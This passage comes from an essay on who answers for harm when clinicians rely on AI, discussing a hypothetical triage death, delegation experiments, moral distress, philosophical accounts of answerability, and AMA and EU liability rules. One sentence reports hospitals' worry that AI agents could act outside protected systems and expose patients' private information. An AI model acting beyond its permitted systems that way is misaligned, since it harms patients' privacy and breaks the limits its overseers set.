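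Seventeen volunteers cannot show how common these feelings are. The trainees were also talking to fellow doctors, which makes it harder to admit relying on a machine. Their remarks about feeling less responsible were mostly about what could happen. One said, "It could be that you feel less responsible as a doctor." They had chosen to use the AI, usually on their own devices, while the triage nurse has to use the software her hospital bought.

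American physicians sounded more worried about blame. *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from early 2022 with 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors in a single health system. One of the hypothetical cases they discussed involved a tool that identifies patients at risk of suicide. One psychiatrist thought that if a colleague sat back and trusted the machine, and a patient then died by suicide, the death would still be the colleague's fault, because a doctor is supposed to oversee the system.

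A family doctor imagined the opposite situation, in which the tool flags a patient, the doctor talks to him and judges that he is in no immediate danger, and he later kills himself. The family doctor wondered whether the flag would create liability. The two cases give a doctor reason to fear blame whether she trusts the tool or overrules it, though she may have acted sensibly in overruling it. That fear could make her more careful, or it could make her send every flagged patient to hospital. Neither doctor described a real death, and both talked about fault or liability, which may differ from how responsible they would feel afterwards.

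### Delegating to escape blame

People who can avoid blame by handing a decision to a machine have a reason to do so even when the machine is no better than they are. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested this in *Hiding Behind Machines* with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's pay. The other participant received extra money if a randomly selected answer was right. For some, the substitute was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many errors as the people in the room.

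The participants whose pay was at stake could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 points, each worth ten cents. They stated in advance what they would do in each situation. The table shows the average change.

| Available substitute and outcome | Decision-maker used own answers | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Person, wrong answer | +7.29 | +8.26 |
| Algorithm, wrong answer | +8.53 | +12.96 |
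| Person, right answer | +20.28 | +20.94 |
| Algorithm, right answer | +23.78 | +27.00 |

After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the algorithm did 4.43 points better than people who had relied on themselves, a barely statistically significant difference. Delegating to a person gave no significant advantage. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people avoid punishment. However, the average participant rewarded even failure, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward.

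The evidence that algorithms provide a special excuse is weak. Feier and colleagues tested each comparison separately and did not report whether the advantage of delegating to an algorithm was significantly larger than that of delegating to a person. Delegating to the algorithm also brought 3.22 extra points when the answer was right. That difference was not significant, but it is close enough to the 4.43 extra points for a wrong answer that participants may have liked the choice to use an algorithm whatever the outcome.

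The decision-makers made little use of the excuse, if there was one. When the substitute was an algorithm, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, a difference that could be due to chance. They were more likely to delegate the more errors they thought they had made, which was considerate because somebody else's money was at stake.

A clinician in the loop receives advice rather than handing over the whole decision, so experiments on advice are closer to her situation. In the punishment experiment from *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, evaluators could spend up to 20 points to punish a selfish person. They spent an average of 5.41 points when the person had received no advice, 4.35 when the person had followed a human's advice to be selfish, and 4.33 when that advice came from an AI. Bad advice therefore partly excused the selfish person,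 and did so about equally whether it came from a human or an AI.

Delegation may also change what people are willing to do. The same paper describes experiments by Köbis and others in which people could earn money by lying. They were more dishonest when they delegated the task to an AI than when they did it themselves, especially if they could give the AI a general goal instead of explicit rules. A vague goal lets a person tell herself that she never asked for a lie. In a hospital, this temptation is greater for managers than for the nurse. A manager who sets the triage software to shorten average waits never has to decide that women with unusual symptoms should wait longer, although that may be the result.

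These experiments involved small sums of money, and most measured behaviour rather than guilt. In one of them, Strobel and Kirchkamp did ask about guilt and, according to Feier and colleagues, found no significant difference between people who shared a decision with a machine and those who shared it with another person.

### Moral distress

A clinician may also suffer when she believes she knows what is right but cannot do it. *Clinicians’ Perceptions About Institutional Factors in Moral Distress* traces the term *moral distress* to Jameton, who used it for cases in which institutions, hierarchies or society prevent clinicians from acting on their ethical values. Clinicians who experience it have worse health, burn out more often and are more likely to leave their profession. A common source is giving life-sustaining treatment that seems to do the patient no good. Clinicians believe that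 20% to 40% of seriously ill patients receive such treatment near the end of life.

Moral distress in intensive care may also lead to guilt and exhaustion that impair clinicians' decisions, according to *The effect of moral distress experienced by intensive care nurses*. A nurse in that state is less able to catch a machine's errors.

There are very few studies of moral distress among clinicians who use AI in intensive care or at the end of life. The nearest work concerns nurses and AI more generally. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* examines how moral distress, tiredness from constant alerts and how safe nurses feel speaking up in their team relate to whether they say they intend to override an AI. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review, cites research by Bodur and others that found unclear accountability for AI errors to be a main source of anxiety among nurses. Neither paper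 shows how clinicians feel when an AI has made a recommendation and the patient then dies.

An AI's effect on a clinician's moral distress probably depends on whether the clinician agrees with its recommendation and is free to reject it. *Moral Injury Beyond Burnout* describes an intensive care doctor who has one free bed and two patients with a good claim to it. If an AI recommended the patient the doctor already favoured, she might feel some of the relief that the German trainees described. If it recommended the other patient and hospital policy told her to comply, the AI would add to her distress, because she would have to carry out a decision she thought was wrong.

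The triage nurse who received a misleading summary would not have felt moral distress when she confirmed the ranking, because nothing seemed wrong. Any guilt would have come later. The nurse who recognised a heart attack but followed the software because her managers insisted would have felt moral distress at once.

An accurate AI could cause moral distress too, by alerting clinicians to dangers they can't avert. One family doctor whom Stroud and colleagues interviewed said that a suicide warning is no use if it comes with advice to see a counsellor and there is no counsellor. A doctor using the tool might learn that a patient is in danger, which they might not otherwise have known, and still have nowhere to send the patient.

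## Responsibility without fault, and the responsibility of hospitals and developers

A nurse who could not have noticed the woman's heart attack may still feel that she ought to speak to the family, and many people would think less of her if she refused. If she owes the family something even though she did nothing wrong, supporters of human-in-the-loop rules can defend the rules without relying on blame. The rules would ensure that someone who dealt with the patient has to answer for her death, even when nobody deserves punishment.

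### The lorry driver

One of Bernard Williams's examples of moral luck is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used it to illustrate *agent-regret*, which is sorrow at a terrible outcome together with the wish that one's own actions had not contributed to it. A bystander may grieve for the child just as much, but only the driver can feel agent-regret.

The driver does not seem responsible for the death. Yet he seems to owe the child's parents an explanation and an apology, and people normally owe these only for things they are responsible for. These three claims cannot all be true. Kiener (2025) calls this the Lorry Driver Paradox and resolves it with *strict moral answerability*, a form of responsibility that requires no fault.

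According to Kiener, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Drivers have a duty to guard against hitting people, so the lorry driver is answerable. In another of Kiener's examples, which *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans* retells, someone opens a door and breaks a vase standing behind it. People have no duty to guard against breaking vases in this way, so this person owes no explanation. Most of us would apologise anyway, but the vase's owner could hardly demand an apology, whereas the parents can demand an answer from the driver.

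Kiener's argument builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The driver had reason to keep the child safe. He can no longer do that, but he can acknowledge his part, explain what precautions he took and assure the parents that he takes their loss seriously. Shrugging the death off as bad luck would insult them. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes and does not claim to have proved it.

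David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, disagrees. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver has no bad judgement to defend or correct. One could accept this and still think the driver should talk to the parents out of decency. The disagreement matters for human-in-the-loop rules because a kind hospital chaplain could do what decency requires, but if the duty comes from having helped to cause the death, only someone who did so can fulfil it.

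Someone who is answerable may also be to blame. If the driver's account reveals that he had been texting, the parents can blame him as well, but he avoids blame if he shows that he took proper care. Kiener contrasts this with strict liability in law, where proof of care makes no difference.

### Answering for advice that the clinician cannot explain

Alberto Giubilini applies this account to medicine in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*. Suppose a doctor relies on an AI that misses an early skin cancer, and the cancer becomes untreatable. She has a professional duty to prevent harm to her patients, and her decision to use the AI contributed to this harm, so she owes the patient an explanation. She may have a good one, such as that the AI was better at diagnosis than she was. Giubilini argues that people who deny that AI creates a responsibility gap, on the grounds that doctors remain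 responsible for its mistakes, must be thinking of answerability rather than blame. He does not decide whether there is such a gap.

The triage nurse also has a duty to protect patients, but she did not choose the software. She contributed by confirming the ranking, which is enough for Kiener because he counts partial contributions. If she had only been watching the queue, she would have contributed by failing to step in, and Kiener leaves such omissions aside. She is therefore more clearly answerable when she approves the ranking, even though the public seems to judge a nurse about the same in both roles.

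The managers who bought the software and the developers who trained it also contributed to the death, and they too had duties to guard against it. This is why Kiener thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility. But if that is right, many people would still be answerable if the hospital removed the nurse from the loop. Supporters of the rule therefore cannot claim that she is needed for anyone to be answerable, only that she adds a person who dealt with this patient and whom the family can ask what happened that night.

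Her answer may still have value even if she cannot explain why the software ranked the woman last. Kiener argues that answering does not require a sophisticated report, and that a short statement can be enough when everyone knows the person was not at fault. Große (2026), a medical student, writes in *Responsibility Beyond the Black Box* that a cardiologist told her she might be among the last students to learn to listen to hearts properly, because AI would take over the skill. She argues that a doctor who cannot explain how an AI classifies heart sounds can still justify relying on it by pointing to its proven reliability.

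The family will probably ask why the nurse trusted the software, and this justification answers that question. They will probably also ask whether anyone looked at the woman. If the nurse did, she can tell them what she saw and asked, which may reveal that the summary left out the discomfort in the woman's arm. If she confirmed the ranking without looking, an honest answer is still better than none, but it does little to justify having a nurse confirm the rankings.

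The pace of work also affects what a nurse can explain to a family. A nurse with fifteen seconds for each ranking could tell every family only that the software is usually right, which the hospital could tell them without her. Her answer is useful if she had her own reasons for what she did with this patient. To learn why the software ranked the woman last, the family needs the developer, who can at least test how the ranking changes when the recorded symptoms change.

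### Owning a decision when the AI diagnoses better

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School think accountability will remain the doctor's role however accurate AI becomes. They made this argument in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, and UVA Research News reported it in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing from written cases and health records. But a diagnosis does not determine the treatment. Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials because they have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. A doctor may therefore have good reason to depart from the technically correct treatment, and Parsons and Rodman say someone must answer for that decision.

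They believe clinicians weigh options differently when they know they will answer for the result. A clinician who expects to see the patient again will also consider which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

This argument applies better to treatment than to triage. A man with advanced cancer may prefer a gentler drug that lets him spend the summer at home, and he and his doctor can work out which risks are worth taking. The woman in the emergency department had no unusual goals that would have made an eight-hour wait right for her, and a triage nurse may never see a patient again. If software became better than nurses at recognising who is in danger, Parsons and Rodman's argument would give little reason to have a nurse approve every ranking.

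Their claim about how clinicians weigh options is also partly empirical, and the evidence for it is mixed. In Liu and Wu's simulation, reminders of responsibility at the moment of disagreement were associated with better results, but telling physicians that they bore full responsibility was not.

Parsons and Rodman write that a clinician's ownership of a decision is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in how it turns out. A nurse who clicks "confirm" every fifteen seconds does not meet this condition. A hospital that justifies her role by appealing to accountability must therefore give her enough time to reason about each decision.

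They are right that an AI cannot take ownership of what happens to a patient, but that does not mean the treating clinician must. A hospital that let software choose treatments could apologise for bad outcomes, pay for them and change its practice. It would find it harder to replace the conversation in which the man with cancer decides what matters to him. That conversation is the better reason for keeping a doctor involved, and it has more to do with the quality of the decision than with who answers for it afterwards.

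### Accepting responsibility voluntarily

In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Benjamin Lang, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby argue that opaque medical AI leaves responsibility gaps and that people should choose to fill them. They describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI with a better diagnostic record than the radiologist classifies it as benign with high confidence. He may have disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. She would have had the biopsy if he had worked alone.

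Lang and his co-authors want everyone involved to *responsibilise*, which means accepting some responsibility that they do not strictly bear. Clinicians and hospitals would take responsibility for explaining the AI's advice to patients and making amends for harm, and developers for anticipating errors and preventing them from happening again. The radiologist might tell a patient harmed in this way that he had relied on a technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this had gravely harmed her, and that he was sorry to have failed in his duty to protect her health. The hospital might help with her losses even if it did not regard the error as malpractice, and the developer would use the error to improve the system.

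Lang and his co-authors identify the gaps using the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. One of their examples is explaining how an opaque system reached its answer. By the same principle, the division of tasks cannot give a clinician a duty to provide that explanation. She can honestly tell the patient that she used an AI and that nobody can say exactly how it reached its answer, but this doesn't close the gap.

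They also suggest that saying "it was my fault" can be a way of accepting responsibility without believing that one deserves it. In a hospital this could do real damage. If the nurse who received the misleading summary told the family that the death was her fault, she would be volunteering to be a moral crumple zone. The family would believe something false, and the managers might see no need to fix the summary. Saying she is at fault does not make it true, so she can sensibly take on only the duty to answer. She can truthfully say that she confirmed the ranking, that she is sorry, and that she will help find out what went wrong.

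Kiener defends a power of this kind, arguing that suitably placed people can make themselves responsible for harm an AI has caused simply by declaring that they are, much as a promise creates an obligation. They can do so after the fact. Critics object that a declaration cannot create responsibility where there was none. Kiener could reply that, under strict answerability, the people involved were already answerable, and the declaration only makes it fair to turn to one of them first.

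This would help with a practical problem he sees in the abundance of responsibility. The woman's family cannot question every programmer, tester, manager and nurse who played a part, and singling one of them out would be arbitrary and unjust. But if the head of the emergency department volunteers to answer for what happened, the family can hold her to that commitment without treating her unfairly.

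However, people who are free to accept responsibility are also free to decline it. A conscientious nurse is likely to accept it, while a software company may keep quiet on its lawyers' advice. Responsibility would then fall on the people with the strongest consciences, who may have had the least control over the system.

Lang and his co-authors answer with what the philosopher Shlomo Cohen calls *forced supererogation*, in which accepting responsibility is especially praiseworthy and refusing is wrong but not blameworthy. This combination is hard to defend. The usual excuses for doing wrong are lack of control and lack of knowledge, but a hospital director who refuses to meet the family knows what she is doing and could easily do otherwise. If refusing is wrong, she seems to deserve blame for it, and meeting the family would simply be her duty.

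Kiener can say that the lorry driver remains answerable even if he refuses and drives away. That is true, but it does not help the parents if he never comes back. A hospital could do more by making the duty part of a job. After any death that followed AI-assisted triage, a named senior manager would have to meet the family, find out what happened and report back to them. She would accept this duty when she took the post and could not decline it in awkward cases. The hospital's contract could also require the developer to investigate and explain its part. This solves the problem of refusal, and it would work equally well whether or not a nurse approved the rankings.

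### The American dispute over who should be liable

The American Medical Association wants physicians to keep the final decision but not to carry all the liability for it. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association's liability framework of 29 October 2026 divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that settle in advance which party covers the other's losses. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) says the framework builds on the association's recent guidance on how organisations should use and govern clinical AI.

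*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports the AMA's guiding principle that accountability should go to the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce harm. This is also a reasonable moral principle, because it assigns accountability according to knowledge and control. For the triage death, it therefore gives much the same results as asking who deserves blame, and the nurse would be accountable only if she had the symptoms in front of her and time to read them.

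In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. When an organisation requires the use of a particular product, the AMA wants hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors that result.

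Legal and medical experts whom Bettelheim cites give triage as an example, because software may misjudge how ill a patient is without the doctor knowing. Responsibility for the triage death would then fall on the vendor and the hospital, which required its staff to use the software. But the AMA is asking for protection for physicians. A nurse may have even less freedom than a doctor to refuse a tool, so a law that protected only physicians would exclude one of the people who need it most.

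The AMA's positions also conflict somewhat. If physicians should have the final say because they are accountable for the decision, protecting them from liability weakens the reason for letting them have it. The association could reply that physicians would still be liable for their own carelessness and would still have to answer to the patient even when they owed no compensation. This reply is fair, provided that "using a tool as intended" includes checking its advice.

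A badly designed shield could also encourage doctors to defer. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, model a doctor who cares only about liability and receives advice from an AI that gives no explanation. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right and *L* the cost to the doctor of full liability. If she follows wrong advice, the manufacturer may share the liability, so she bears a cost *S* that is no greater than *L*. Her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*S* if she follows the advice and *pL* if she rejects it. She protects herself by following it whenever

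*p* > *S* / (*S* + *L*).

If she bears full liability either way, the threshold is one half, so she follows advice that is more likely right than wrong. If the manufacturer takes half of the liability for wrong advice, the threshold falls to one third, so she would follow advice that she thought had only a 40% chance of being right for her patient. If a shield removed all her liability for following the AI, *S* would be zero and she would never have a legal reason to overrule it.

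The model exaggerates the effect, because real doctors care about their patients and rejecting correct advice does not always lead to full liability. But it does show a danger in protecting only doctors who agree with the AI. A law protecting doctors who use AI sensibly would also need to cover reasonable decisions to overrule it.

Developers can benefit when doctors have the final say. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The ruling settled legal responsibility in that case, but it does not show that the developer had done nothing wrong. A contract that leaves the decision to someone else does not absolve a company that knows its product misses certain patients.

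According to Tanner, Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference in New York that many health systems and leading AI companies were in a "standoff" over who would control AI agents and be responsible for them. He said that in most American states, the healthcare provider is liable if something goes wrong while it is using an AI tool. Hospitals are especially worried that agents could act outside protected systems and expose patients' private information.

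Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how systems perform, because flaws in a black box are hard to find. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Each group favours an arrangement that would reduce its own burden, which is a reason to examine its arguments carefully but not to dismiss them. A hospital often cannot see why the software makes a mistake, and a developer cannot decide how many nurses are on duty, which supports making each responsible for what it controls.

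Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, according to Tanner. Anderson said that Utah was considering shared liability and that the insurance might be a sign that technology companies are accepting some of that liability. But one policy is weak evidence of a trend, and renewing a prescription is usually a less serious decision than whether a new patient can wait.

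If the triage developer had similar insurance, the woman's family would be more likely to collect money after a successful claim. An insurer that charged more for dangerous software would also give the developer a reason to improve it. But insurance does not settle whether the developer was at fault, and it does not oblige anybody to speak to the family. Even if the lorry driver's insurer pays the parents in full, he still has a duty to speak to them.

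### Compensation for a defective product

In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, explicitly including software, whether or not anyone was negligent. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Wei and colleagues explain that product liability is based on the idea that those who profit from a product should also bear the costs when it proves defective. Under this reasoning, a developer can be liable without deserving blame.

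The woman's family would still have to show that the triage software was defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given how the manufacturer presents it, how people can reasonably be expected to use it and when it went on sale. Wei and colleagues think that a diagnostic algorithm that fails to identify a lesion might not count as defective, because it performs poorly without being unsafe in itself.

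This distinction is difficult to apply to triage, where the software is meant to keep dangerously ill people from waiting. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire is unsafe, although it did not start the fire. But no triage system will recognise every heart attack, so one missed patient does not prove a defect. The family would have a stronger case if they could show that the software regularly ranked women too low when they had a heart attack without chest pain.

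The developer cannot defend the product just by saying that a nurse was supposed to catch such errors. The directive takes foreseeable use into account, and a developer can foresee that busy nurses will confirm most of the rankings they see. A product that is safe only if nurses check every ranking thoroughly is not safe in the emergency department where the hospital will use it.

Manufacturers have rarely faced such claims in Europe. Wei and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found only 547 product liability cases, across all kinds of products, in 25 EU member states between 2000 and 2016. They attribute this partly to the high cost of litigation, which rises with technical complexity, and expect patients to pursue the doctor or the hospital instead because that is simpler. The revised directive makes it easier to prove a defect in technically complex cases, which may make claims against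 manufacturers more common.

Human oversight also affects who pays. Wei and colleagues say that manufacturers face less liability while a human user is in control, and would face more if their systems reached judgements without supervision. A human-in-the-loop rule can therefore help turn clinicians and their hospitals into liability sinks, a drawback its supporters should consider.

### Whether sharing responsibility dilutes it

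If the nurse, the hospital and the developer are all responsible, each may leave the problem to the others. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) compare this with the bystander effect, in which nobody present feels responsible enough to act. They argue that responsibility gaps result from managing this diffusion of responsibility badly, but they do not think having several candidates for responsibility is always harmful. In German hospitals, the head physician is legally responsible for a department and the management for staff and equipment, while a patient can still sue the treating doctor personally for malpractice.

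Kiener rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people join in. He cites the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility is not something to cut up like a pie. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the death. If neither shot would have killed by itself, Kiener allows that a smaller contribution may weaken a person's obligation to answer for the death, though it does not remove that obligation.

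This is a good answer to the claim that shared responsibility must be weaker, but people can be fully responsible and still not feel it. Compensation also differs from blame because the family's losses need paying only once, so each party can save money by getting another to pay. If a hospital announced that "everyone is responsible" for triage, its staff might therefore check less, and lawyers might argue longer over who pays.

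Hospitals can reduce this danger by giving people separate tasks instead of having them share one. The developer would test the software on patients with unusual heart attacks and tell hospitals how often it missed them. The hospital would make sure the summary included every symptom and that nurses had time to read it. The nurse would look at the patient and move her forward if something seemed wrong. If the summary left out the woman's arm discomfort, the hospital could not say that the nurse shared responsibility for the omission, because checking the summary was not her task.

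Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the AMA's framework likewise gives each party distinct responsibilities. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, proposes a framework that covers a system's whole life, including monitoring it, investigating incidents, and communicating with patients who seek redress. Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for when organisations have not clearly assigned such tasks or do not carry them out, even though relevant law exists.

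Whoever divides tasks between people and AI also needs to ensure that people have the skills for their share. Große argues that if medical schools reduce training in listening to hearts because AI can do it, the institutions are accountable for the resulting risks. Similarly, a hospital that lets nurses lose the ability to recognise an unusual heart attack cannot later rely on them to notice one the software has missed.

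Some tasks will still be done by neither party. The developer may assume that the hospital checked the summary after installing the software, while the hospital assumes that the developer did so before selling it. Someone has to look for these missed tasks, and the hospital is usually best placed to do so because it chose the software, sets the staffing and can find out which patients were harmed. It can ask the developer to help and to pay part of the cost. It cannot hand the job to a triage nurse by giving her a button to press, since she sees one patient at a time and cannot know what the summary left out.
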